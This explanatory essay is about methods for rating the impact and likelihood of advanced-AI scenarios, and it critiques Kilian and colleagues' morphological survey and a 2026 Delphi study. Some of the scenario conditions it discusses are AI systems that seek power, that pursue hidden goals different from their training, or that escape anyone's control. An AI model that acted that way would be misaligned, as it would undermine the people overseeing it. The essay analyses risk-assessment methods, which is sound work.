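# Rating the impact of AI scenarios and combining it with likelihood

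## Impact, likelihood and the scales used to rate them

Governments, companies and researchers who plan for advanced AI often use scenarios, which describe a course of AI development or deployment and its consequences. People who compare scenarios usually ask how likely each one is and how large its effects would be. Much of their vocabulary comes from engineering, where analysts developed it for nuclear reactors and similar hazards.

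In one scenario, a single company builds an AI system about as capable as its own researchers, uses it to design its successors, and within months has systems far more capable than its rivals'. Nobody outside the company has time to respond. In a second scenario, there is no such jump, and firms, hospitals and public offices gradually hand work over to AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes such agents as systems that plan, act and pursue goals autonomously across almost all tasks that people can do. After twenty years, most routine decisions pass through these agents. Prices have fallen, some occupations have disappeared, and switching the agents off would stop the economy.

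Both the slow and the fast scenario could be catastrophic. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate catastrophic risks. Even if the slow one is more likely, it doesn't necessarily deserve more attention. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare AI with defence planning, where a conflict over Taiwan calls for full preparation even if planners think it improbable, because the consequences would be so great. Bengio and colleagues go further and argue for precaution where severity is extreme and nobody can establish the likelihood. Such arguments depend heavily on the estimate of impact.

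Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. People describe it by its speed and by who controls it, so "fast takeoff under one developer" specifies both. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) builds its scenarios by combining what it calls conditions. A condition is one possible state of one aspect of a scenario, such as "fast takeoff" for the speed of transition.

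Likelihood is the probability, or rated plausibility, that a scenario or condition occurs. Impact is the size of a scenario's consequences, good or bad, if it occurs, and severity is the size of the harmful consequences alone. Cheaper medical care from AI agents, for example, would count towards impact but not severity. Ratings of impact and severity assume that the scenario happens, so an expert can think a fast takeoff is nearly impossible and still rate its impact at the top of the scale without contradiction.

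### Risk as a list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. Each line of the answer is a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ describes a scenario, $p_i$ is its probability and $x_i$ measures the damage. The risk is the whole list:

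$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

A hypothetical list of scenarios for the spread of AI agents over ten years might have three mutually exclusive entries. The agents cause negligible losses (probability 0.70), a failure in payment systems that costs $1 billion (0.25), or a payment failure that spreads and costs $100 billion (0.05). Adding the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, gives a 0.05 chance of losing at least $100 billion and a 0.30 chance of losing at least $1 billion. These sums form a descending staircase when plotted against the size of the loss. Kaplan and Garrick draw a smooth line through the staircase and call it the risk curve.

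They reject the popular formula that risk is probability times consequence. A rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product, but they consider the two clearly different, so they prefer to say that risk is probability *and* consequence. They also object to multiplying probability by consequence for each scenario on the list and adding up the results. That sum is the mean of the risk curve, and they regard the whole curve as the risk because one number cannot carry so much information.

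The definition also covers several types of damage. If a scenario kills people and destroys property, $x$ becomes a vector with one entry for each type of damage, and the curve becomes a surface. Kaplan and Garrick's example is a table for a 1,000-mile train shipment of spent nuclear fuel, in which each cell gives the probability that at least a certain number of people receive at least a certain dose of radiation. The table doesn't specify how to weigh a small dose to many people against a large dose to a few, so anyone who wants to rank two shipments has to decide that separately.

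Critics of the reactor studies of the 1970s complained that no list of accidents is ever complete, and that the worrying scenarios were the ones nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and added an "other" category to the list, with its own probability. An analyst estimating that probability always has at least one piece of evidence, which is that nothing in the category has happened yet. This is less reassuring for advanced AI than for reactors, because most of the AI scenarios people have already described haven't happened either.

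Kaplan and Garrick's account of probability also matters here, because a takeoff would happen at most once and nobody can count how often takeoffs occur. They use "frequency" for the results of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give that confidence a fixed meaning, they imagine a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. By the same standard, an expert who gives a fast takeoff a probability of 0.1 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 100 or lower. On this view, probabilities are needed precisely because data are lacking, but that doesn't make the expert's number a good one.

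### Definitions in law and standards

Legislators and standards bodies have adopted the same two components. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of a harm's probability and severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). In the United States, *Framing Risk* (2023) is the opening section of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It describes risk as a composite measure of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST is now revising the framework.

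The AI Act's definition of risk counts only harm, which corresponds to severity as defined above. NIST's definition covers consequences that are positive, negative or both, which corresponds to impact, but it narrows to harm and its likelihood when the concern is a negative event. The savings from AI agents therefore belong in the assessment alongside the failures under NIST's broader definition but not under the Act's, although regulators may weigh them at another stage.

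Neither text specifies an operation for "combination" or "composite". *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that the Commission has not presented a method of calculation, and considers several readings. A regulator could multiply probability by severity and call a system high-risk when the product passes a threshold, but an extremely severe and very improbable harm can then come out as minimal risk. A regulator could instead look at severity first and estimate probability only for systems whose potential harm is grave enough, or sort by probability first and then look at severity. Each procedure picks out a different set of systems. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act leans towards severity first, because it prohibits some practices, such as real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places, based on how gravely they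 interfere with fundamental rights, without weighing how probable the harm is, though it does list exceptions.

The word "probability" is slippery as well, since a probability always belongs to some particular event. Gasiola and colleagues contrast the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that some interaction does so during a year. The difference is large for widely used agents. Suppose that an agent causes harm in one interaction in a million and that interactions are independent. Over three million interactions a year, the chance of at least one harm is

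$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.95$$

So a company could correctly describe the same agent as almost never harmful or as almost certain to do harm this year, which is why a likelihood rating means little without a stated event and period.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

Experts who rate severity rarely count deaths or dollars. They more often pick a level, say 3 out of 5, and what anyone can do with that 3 depends on the type of scale. The usual classification comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by the changes a person can make to the numbers without losing any of the information in them. (He began with the nominal scale, on which numbers are mere names, like those on footballers' shirts.)

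The numbers on an ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, give only an order. Any relabelling that keeps the order is as good as the original, so 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 10, 100. Medians and percentiles are legitimate because the middle item stays in the middle under every such relabelling, but means, sums and products are, strictly speaking, not legitimate.

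An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant and adding another constant, $x' = ax + b$, loses no information. Differences and means are meaningful on this scale, but ratios are not, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero. Examples include length, number of deaths and amount of money in dollars. Values can be converted to another unit only by multiplying them by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. All the usual arithmetic is valid, so we can say that one loss is twice another, or multiply a loss by a probability.

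Most ratings of AI severity are ordinal. Their designers usually attach anchors, which are descriptions or figures that define each level. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines "substantial" physical harm as 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" as up to 1 million deaths, and "catastrophic" as more than that. The levels are in order, but the steps between them are far from equal in deaths. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) takes an existing NIST scale for rating impacts and adds factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society.

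Researchers still calculate with ordered labels. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a survey of machine learning researchers, scored five possible outcomes of human-level machine intelligence from 2 for "extremely good" down to −2 for "extremely bad". It weighted the scores by each respondent's probabilities and got a median expected value of 0.59. That figure depends on all the steps being equal, including the last step down to "extremely bad". Stevens observed that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, but warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

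Multiplication is even more sensitive to how the levels are labelled. In an invented example, a fast takeoff has probability 0.3 and severity level 3, and the slow spread of agents has probability 0.5 and severity level 2. The table gives the product of probability and severity for each scenario under four labellings of the same three levels.

| Labels for the three levels | Fast takeoff | Spread of agents | Ranked first |
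|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Spread of agents |
| 10, 20, 30 | 9 | 10 | Spread of agents |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Fast takeoff |
| 1, 10, 100 | 30 | 5 | Fast takeoff |

The takeoff is rated more severe than the spread of agents under every labelling, but their ranking by product depends on the labels. The spread of agents is 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 1.67 times as probable, so the takeoff ranks first only when its severity label is more than 1.67 times the other label. With 1, 2, 3 that ratio is 1.5, so the spread of agents ranks first. With 1, 10, 100 it is 10, so the takeoff does. Multiplying 1, 2, 3 by 10 doesn't change the ratio, which is why rescaling is harmless on a ratio scale. Subtracting 1 from each label, to get 0, 1, 2, keeps the steps equal but raises the ratio to 2 and puts the takeoff first, so equal steps are not enough to make the product meaningful. The experts who chose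 "level 3" and "level 2" gave only an order of severity, which doesn't determine the ratio.

### Risk matrices, expected loss and four ways to handle impact

A risk matrix is a table with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other, and a priority such as "low", "medium" or "high" in each cell. The simplest version has two levels of each, so four cells. Users can read the priority off the table without multiplying anything, but it is disputed whether the matrix puts risks in the right order.

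Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability:

$$E = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

For the invented list of agent failures above, the expected loss is 0.25 × $1 billion + 0.05 × $100 billion = $5.25 billion. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page for engineers, gives the unit as euros per year when the probabilities are annual and the losses are in euros. A certain loss of $5.25 billion would have the same expected loss but a very different risk curve, and Kaplan and Garrick objected to losing that information. Saeri and colleagues report that the international risk management standard ISO 31000 nonetheless advises organisations to prioritise by likelihood-weighted impact. Any single number or rank that combines likelihood with impact is an importance score, including a cell in a matrix, a product of ratings or an expected loss.

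People who compare AI scenarios handle impact in four main ways. Some rank it, as Kilian and colleagues did by having experts rate the impact and likelihood of 47 separate conditions and then combining the ratings. Saeri and colleagues described five levels of severity and had each expert spread probability over them. Analysts who want an expected loss estimate the damage in a single unit, such as dollars or deaths, and multiply it by its probability. Others fix the outcome in advance and ask only for its probability, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) did with human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

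## Ranking the impact and likelihood of takeoff and deployment conditions

People who want to explore AI futures rather than predict them may not need to know how many deaths or how much financial loss a fast takeoff would cause. They can use a rough ranking to separate dangerous conditions from mild ones, then write a scenario for each type of combination. Kilian and colleagues built their study on this idea, and the case for it is fairly strong. Nobody has data on takeoffs, so any figure for the damage would be mostly guesswork, but many researchers have a view on whether a fast takeoff would be more destabilising than a slow one. An error in one rating also matters little if the condition still ends up in the right group.

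Planners who write alternative futures usually choose two uncertainties, such as the speed of takeoff and the number of developers, put them on two axes and describe the four corners. Kilian wanted to include many more uncertainties, partly in the hope of finding combinations nobody had written about. He collected the answers in 2022. Kilian and colleagues posted a first version of the study that November, nine months before the journal *Futures* published it, and the new models they discuss are Google's PaLM, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato.

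### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis is a method for studying problems that have many parts and are hard to measure. An analyst splits the problem into dimensions, lists the possible conditions of each, and considers what happens when one condition from every dimension holds at once. Takeoff, for example, has four conditions in the study: slow, moderate uncontrolled, moderate competitive and fast. Diffusion, meaning how widely advanced AI spreads, has three: decentralised (anyone can get it through open-source networks), multipolar (leading companies in several countries keep pace with each other) and centralised (one laboratory or government programme has it). Takeoff and diffusion together give 4 × 3 = 12 combinations, and adding a timeline with three conditions gives 36.

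Kilian and colleagues used 14 dimensions. Six describe the technology: capability, takeoff, diffusion, timeline, the technical paradigm, and whatever might accelerate progress. Three more cover the race between countries and companies, the dominant type of risk, and the main technical safety problem. The remaining five concern control, and include who develops the first advanced system, where, and under what governance. Four dimensions have four conditions each and ten have three, so the number of complete combinations is

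$$4^4 \times 3^{10} = 15{,}116{,}544$$

Fifteen million scenarios are too many for anyone to read, so researchers usually narrow them down with a cross-consistency assessment. A small group of experts goes through the conditions two at a time and strikes out pairs that can't occur together. Striking out one pair removes every combination that contains it. In the study, for example, "low" capability means that AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022, and a fast takeoff means that a roughly human-level system becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. These can't both happen, and removing the pair would eliminate one combination in sixteen, or 944,784 of them.

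Morphological analysis doesn't normally involve rating impact or likelihood at all. Kilian and colleagues added a survey to it, in which respondents rated every condition separately, and then worked through five steps:

1. They averaged the respondents' ratings, which gave each condition one score for impact and one for likelihood, and laid out all the conditions along both sides of a large table.
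2. They removed inconsistent pairs and gave each remaining pair the average of its two impact scores and the average of its two likelihood scores.
3. They calculated correlations between the ratings and drew them as a network, to look for conditions that belonged together.
4. They sorted the pairs into groups with an algorithm called k-means.
5. They wrote a description of a possible future for each group.

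The study reports that 1,120 pairs remained after the second step, which is more than its listed conditions can form. It refers to 47 conditions, but its tables and its calculation of the fifteen million combinations contain 46, and even 47 can form only 1,081 pairs. The likely explanation is that the survey also asked about three speculative routes to superintelligence, such as the internet becoming intelligent without anyone noticing, and that these went into the table as a fifteenth dimension. That would make 49 conditions, which form 1,119 pairs across different dimensions, one short of the reported figure. If this is right, the consistency step removed only pairs within a single dimension, such as fast takeoff with slow takeoff, and kept pairs such as low capability with fast takeoff.

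K-means treats each pair as a point on a chart, with impact along one side and likelihood along the other. The analyst decides how many groups there should be. The algorithm starts with that many provisional centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Kilian and colleagues settled on four groups, so the number of futures was their choice rather than something they discovered in the data. They then matched the individual conditions to the groups and wrote these four futures:

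| Future | Takeoff and diffusion | Arrival of advanced AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Slow, decentralised | After about 2062 | Misuse, especially cyber-attacks |
| Accelerating Change | Moderate competitive, multipolar | About 2042 to 2062 | Technology outpaces institutions |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Unexpected, spread across many interacting agents | About 2042 to 2062 | Misaligned goals in systems nobody controls |
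| Emergence | Fast, centralised | Before 2042 | AI systems that seek power |

### What the respondents were rating

The survey asked how likely each condition was and, if it occurred, "what overall impact would you expect it to have on society and security". Kilian's worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, offered five answers for how the condition would affect security: "greatly increase", "somewhat increase", "no effect", "somewhat decrease" and "greatly decrease". None of the five is tied to a concrete example, such as the $100 billion in damage that MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses to illustrate catastrophic harm.

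This scale runs from very good to very bad, with "no effect" in the middle. The published scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are worse. If the five answers are evenly spaced, "no effect" is 0.5. The results fit that reading, because some of the lowest scores went to ideal corporate governance (0.12), international cooperation (0.13) and strong international governance (0.15). Respondents probably meant that these conditions would improve security a great deal, although Kilian and colleagues describe the first two as among the conditions with the lowest impact. A condition would score around 0.5 if respondents expected it to make no difference, or if half rated it very good and half very bad. Respondents could also choose "no effect" when they couldn't tell which way a condition would go.

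Another difficulty is that respondents largely compared conditions within one dimension. An early version of the survey, *Scenario Mapping*, told them to pick the most or least of the group if all its conditions seemed negative, and the published study describes the task as choosing the best, middle or worst option. This probably explains the score for inner misalignment, in which a system ends up with a hidden goal different from the one its developers trained it to pursue. It scored only 0.56, close to "no effect", although respondents were supposed to imagine that such failures had become the most dangerous concern. The other options in its group were power-seeking (0.84) and misaligned goals in general (0.70), so a respondent could easily have rated inner misalignment the mildest of three serious problems. Multipolar diffusion also scored 0.56, but that doesn't mean respondents considered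 it as bad as inner misalignment.

The likelihood scale came from a risk management guide by the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation. Kilian's online form, headed *Instructions*, gave two different sets of percentages for the scale's five steps. "Very likely" meant 80 to 95% near the top of the form but 91 to 100% just above the questions, where "likely" meant 61 to 90%. A respondent who thought a condition had an 85% chance could therefore correctly choose either "likely" or "very likely". The form also mistakenly described the timeline option "over 40 years" as AI arriving before 2040, which Kilian and colleagues corrected in the published definitions.

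The versions also described a fast takeoff differently. A fast takeoff took minutes, hours or days in the published definitions, "hours/weeks" in the form's answer options, and "hours/days/months" on the worksheet. *Definitions for Conditions*, a reference document for respondents, had no entry for it under takeoff speed but mentioned the "standard hard takeoff" under the highest level of capability.

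Kilian asked respondents to rate likelihood "irrespective of time", although the form mentioned an uncertain year between 2030 and 2100, so the ratings don't apply to a definite period. He also told them to assume that AI could become radically transformative and able to improve itself this century, and that no other catastrophe would disrupt its development. Some experts would dispute these assumptions, so the rated likelihood of a fast takeoff is a poor guide to the chance that one will happen.

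### The ratings of 2022

Kilian and colleagues approached universities with programmes on AI risk, AI companies, machine learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the organisations whose staff responded. They also recruited on AI alignment forums and at conferences on existential risk. They ended up with 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. The scores for the dimensions closest to takeoff and deployment were:

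| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Takeoff | Moderate uncontrolled | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Takeoff | Moderate competitive | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Takeoff | Fast | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Diffusion | Multipolar | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion | Centralised | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Capability | Low | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Capability | Moderate | 0.47 | 0.62 |
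| Capability | AI ecology | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Capability | AGI | 0.74 | 0.51 |

Fast takeoff had the highest impact score of any condition in the survey, just ahead of an AI arms race at 0.86. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means a system that is as capable and general as humans in all domains and could go on to improve itself. "AI ecology", the condition closest to the wide deployment of agents, describes many interacting systems and agents that together reach human or superhuman ability. Respondents considered it more likely than AGI and, at 0.32, rather good for security. That rating would surprise anyone who worries about a gradual handover to AI agents, but respondents were judging the arrival of such agents, not the possible effects of depending on them for twenty years.

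Kilian and colleagues had expected fast takeoff to get a higher likelihood than 0.45. They took this value, together with the 0.38 for centralised diffusion, as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in the older argument for AI risk, in which one system suddenly surpasses everyone. But a single survey is weak evidence that researchers changed their minds. Showing a change would have required an earlier survey with the same questions and similar respondents.

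Many fewer people rated impact than likelihood. Kilian and colleagues suggest that the impact questions were less intuitive because they called for speculation and value judgements, and that "what if" reasoning comes more easily to policy people and long-range risk analysts than to scientists. Feedback from respondents supported this. Another reason may be that Kilian had made a shorter, easier version that asked only about likelihood, which he mentioned while recruiting. Either way, the two scores for a condition come from partly different people, and those who rated impact may have been unusually comfortable with speculation.

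The spread of answers also varied with respondents' self-reported expertise. People with basic knowledge of AI safety gave widely scattered ratings on both scales. Intermediate and expert respondents stayed closer to the mean. They agreed, for example, that AGI would have a high impact, and differed only on how high. Kilian and colleagues think that extreme answers appeal to newcomers and that experience leads to more moderate judgements. They may be right, but people who work in a small field also read the same papers and talk to each other, so their agreement could reflect a shared mistake.

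### Averages of pairs and the rules of probability

As an example of how they scored pairs, Kilian and colleagues combine AGI (impact 0.74, likelihood 0.51) with a competitive takeoff (0.50 and 0.55):

$$\text{impact} = \frac{0.74 + 0.50}{2} = 0.62 \qquad \text{likelihood} = \frac{0.51 + 0.55}{2} = 0.53$$

They report the impact as 0.6. They never multiply impact by likelihood, so they keep two separate scores and avoid the problems of a single importance score.

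The 0.53 can't be the probability that both things happen. Every future with AGI and a competitive takeoff is also a future with AGI, so if AGI has a probability of 0.51, the two together can't have more. In general, when two events have probabilities $p$ and $q$, the probability of both lies between these limits:

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; P(\text{both}) \;\le\; \min(p, q)$$

For this pair, the probability that both conditions hold must be between 0.06 and 0.51. If the conditions were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28, about half of the averaged score of 0.53. That score is only 0.02 above the upper limit, but the average exceeds the upper limit for every pair with unequal scores, because the average of two unequal numbers is always larger than the smaller one. Low capability with a fast takeoff is impossible by definition, yet its averaged score is (0.27 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.36.

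Averaging the probabilities of a scenario's conditions becomes more misleading as conditions are added. Each added condition can only lower the scenario's probability or leave it unchanged, but the average may not fall. A fast takeoff (0.45) under one developer (0.38) within 20 years (0.42) would average about 0.42, but its probability could be at most 0.38, and would be about 0.07 if the three conditions were independent. Detailed scenarios already tend to sound more convincing than vague ones, and averaging adds to this bias by overstating their likelihood.

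The likelihoods within a dimension also don't sum to 1, as they should if exactly one of its conditions occurs. The four for takeoff sum to 0.33 + 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.88. Overlap between conditions, which Kilian's form warned about, could explain part of the excess. An uncontrolled takeoff and a competitive one might well overlap, since governments can race towards a change that then surprises them. But counting those two as a single condition still leaves 0.33 + 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.33, and it's hard to see how a takeoff could last both decades and days. The likelihoods of the three timelines, which hardly overlap, sum to 1.51.

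Impact has no such rules, so two conditions could have a combined effect equal to the average of their separate effects, but this would be a strange coincidence. Weak international governance has an impact score of 0.73, so a fast takeoff with weak governance scores (0.88 + 0.73) / 2 ≈ 0.81, which is less than the 0.88 for a fast takeoff alone. Weak governance therefore appears to make a fast takeoff less harmful. Fast takeoff with strong governance scores about 0.52, very close to "no effect", which implies that a treaty and an inspection agency would almost exactly offset the arrival of superintelligence. They might do much better or much worse than that, and the separate ratings don't show which.

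### Scores for sorting

Kilian's reply is that he wasn't trying to predict anything. Both the form and the published study include this disclaimer, and the study's stated aim is to outline the range of plausible futures. On this view, 0.53 just places AGI with a competitive takeoff near the middle of a chart, among other pairs that people find moderately plausible, and the group is then used as material for a story. Likelihoods that sum to 1.88 are not a problem either, if respondents were rating how plausible each condition seemed rather than dividing up a total.

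Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that, while the survey was running, some respondents complained that several dimensions depended on others and that the conditions weren't all mutually exclusive. They told people to judge each condition independently and to treat the exercise as a ranking. They say respondents then found it easier to complete. In the forum discussions, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and said it was teaching him what not to do with surveys. One commenter objected that a fast takeoff could be anticipated or come as a surprise, and that the survey didn't separate the two. Kilian agreed. He had started with about six types of takeoff, including separate controlled and uncontrolled fast ones, but had cut them to four because people found six too many to rank.

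When a sceptic doubted that anyone could forecast such things, Kilian said he shared the doubt. He wouldn't ask about likelihood in a future version, because the word makes people think of probabilities, which would need more precise questions. He thought impact was even harder to rate, and the ratings of it much less clear. But he kept both ratings because he wanted to combine them. Judged on likelihood alone, a fast takeoff and centralised diffusion would just be fairly unlikely conditions. Adding impact places them among the unlikely but very serious possibilities, which planners are most apt to neglect. He added that earlier projects using the method, on climate change and Arctic politics, had been just as vague and had proved useful.

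This is a reasonable defence of collecting rough ratings, but it's less convincing for averaging them, because a high score can offset a low one, so the averages can also put pairs in the wrong order. Advanced AI first developed in the United States or Europe (0.78) by an individual (0.31) gets an average likelihood of 0.545, which places it above AGI with a competitive takeoff, at 0.53. But the first pair can't have a probability above 0.31, and if the conditions in each pair are independent, the probabilities are 0.24 and 0.28, which reverses the order.

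In their third step, Kilian and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the ratings for a fast takeoff and for advanced AI taking more than 40 years. Correlated ratings only show which opinions tend to go together, but they would still have been useful for combining the conditions. The averages don't account for this correlation, and a fast takeoff has almost the same likelihood score with AI in over 40 years (0.44) as with AI in under 20 years (0.435).

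A related weakness is that k-means groups conditions with similar scores, but similar scores are not evidence that the conditions would occur together. In Emergence, the most dangerous of the four futures, the fast takeoff takes place in East or South Asia. Respondents rated the impact of development in the Asia-Pacific region at 0.66 and in the United States or Europe at 0.20, so the clustering put the Asia-Pacific region with the other high-impact conditions, whether or not any respondent thought a fast takeoff was more likely there.

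K-means also needs more than ranks, because it uses means and distances, which an ordinal scale doesn't support. If the five impact answers are labelled 1 to 5, a pair of conditions rated 1 and 5 averages 3, while a pair rated 3 and 4 averages 3.5. If the top answer is relabelled 10, the first pair averages 5.5 and overtakes the second. So the argument that ranks are enough for exploring futures may be correct, but Kilian and colleagues' procedure treats the numbers as more than ranks.

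They also sometimes go beyond exploration and make claims about what people predict. They report that respondents put the arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years at "66 percent", compare the respondents' timelines with those of earlier forecasting surveys, and conclude that expectations of powerful AI have risen. Readers who see a percentage next to "fast takeoff" will probably make the same mistake.

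The ranks within one dimension are more reliable. The wide gap between fast takeoff (0.88) and slow takeoff (0.20) would remain under most sensible ways of numbering the answers, so the study is decent evidence that its respondents considered a fast takeoff much more dangerous. The gap in likelihood between a moderate takeoff (0.55) and a fast one (0.45) is small, and the inconsistent definitions of "fast" could explain it.

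Estimating the probability of a pair of conditions would require conditional questions. For example, if an expert gives AGI a probability of 0.51, and a competitive takeoff a probability of 0.7 if AGI arrives, the probability of both is 0.51 × 0.7 ≈ 0.36. Kilian mentioned conditional probabilities as an option and hoped to hold a workshop where experts would discuss how one condition affects another. But the 46 conditions form 981 pairs across dimensions, too many for the ten-minute survey that volunteers had been promised, and Kilian had only about six months for the project.

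### Later scenario studies

More recent work with morphological analysis has focused on consistency. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) develops scenarios for the future of human civilisation, rather than for AI risk, to work out which traces of technology a distant observer might detect. It combines possible economies, political systems and societies, using Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to produce arguments about whether each pair could coexist. The researchers then scored each pair themselves, from 0 for no consistency to 3 for high consistency. Low AI capability with a fast takeoff would score 0 on that scale and be excluded, however likely each was thought to be. Because the rating applies to the pair, it also doesn't need to be constructed from two separate ratings.

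*Polyscene* (2026) describes a related method called cross-impact balance analysis. Analysts judge how each condition influences each of the others, and the method keeps only complete combinations in which the influences are consistent. If they thought that an arms race would undermine international governance, for instance, a scenario with an arms race and strong inspections would need some other condition that supported the inspections. This catches problems that a list of forbidden pairs can miss, since an arms race and strong inspections aren't strictly incompatible. *Polyscene* itself generates scenarios closer to the sequences of events in a political or military wargame. Even a consistent set of conditions leaves out the order of events, which could matter a great deal for a takeoff, since safety standards would help more if they arrived a year before the first superhuman system than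 a year after.

Another way to avoid the problem of combination is to write the scenario first and rate it as a whole, so that nobody has to average its parts. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges read a complete scenario and score it from 1 to 5 on severity (how intense the harm would be), magnitude (how many people it would affect) and plausibility. The plausibility score refers to a specific harm in the United States in 2029, so the judges have a definite event and date, which Kilian's respondents lacked. However, they can assess only the scenarios someone has thought to write, whereas Kilian's table also contained ones nobody had. The instructions also state that "most solid cases" fall at level 4 for plausibility, which is likely to push the scores towards 4 and make the scenarios harder to tell apart.

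## Asking for a probability at each level of severity

An expert who gives a single impact rating has to pick one outcome for a scenario that could turn out in several ways. Suppose an expert thinks a fast takeoff would probably go well but has a one-in-five chance of killing millions of people. On a five-point severity scale, level 5 overstates the most likely outcome, level 1 leaves out the disaster, and level 3 describes something the expert doesn't expect. A survey can instead describe each level and ask the expert to divide 100% among them. This expert might put 75% on "negligible", 5% on the middle levels and 20% on "catastrophic".

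Answers in this form follow the rules of probability, at least within one question, so they can't sum to 1.88 as the likelihoods of Kilian's four takeoffs did. They also give a rough version of Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve.

How someone spreads probability across the severity levels can matter as much as the average. One participant in the 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues expected the next five years to bring many narrow AI agents with many small failures, and so put less probability on the extremes. The same person thought a single superintelligence would be closer to all or nothing. Two average ratings could easily hide that difference, which would be useful to anyone comparing a fast takeoff with the gradual spread of agents.

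### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which researchers question a panel anonymously several times and show everyone the group's answers between rounds. Participants can then correct misunderstandings and change their minds without deferring to the most famous participant. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. To qualify, experts needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

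The panel rated 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that condenses 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The risks rated range from discrimination and toxic content to environmental harm and AI systems that pursue their own goals. Few resemble scenarios such as a fast takeoff. "Competitive dynamics", for instance, means a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

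MIT FutureTech, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology research group behind the project, has published the wording of the question it asked experts. They estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk between 2025 and 2030 by dividing 100 points among five levels. They did this twice for each risk, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding any AI-specific mitigations. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

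In the later rounds, participants saw other people's comments, AI-generated summaries of those comments, and charts of the group's answers. The form was pre-filled with their own earlier answers, which saved a lot of work in a long survey but also made it easy to leave a first guess unchanged.

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because it is near enough for experts to extrapolate from visible trends and long enough for a jump in capability. It is too short to cover a scenario in which people hand decisions over to AI agents for twenty years. One participant suspected that all the chances to prevent the worst losses of human agency might fall before 2030, but participants could not express that concern by answering a question about harm by 2030.

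### Five levels in ten areas of harm

Saeri and colleagues gave the levels a common meaning by using a rubric adapted from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research organisation, and from severity scales by Simon Mylius, a researcher at MIT FutureTech. The rubric describes each level in ten areas: physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy.

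| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Infrastructure | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a brief local disruption | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Hospitals unable to function | Systematic voter suppression |
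| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide internet blackout | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Several countries without power | Global collapse of democracy |

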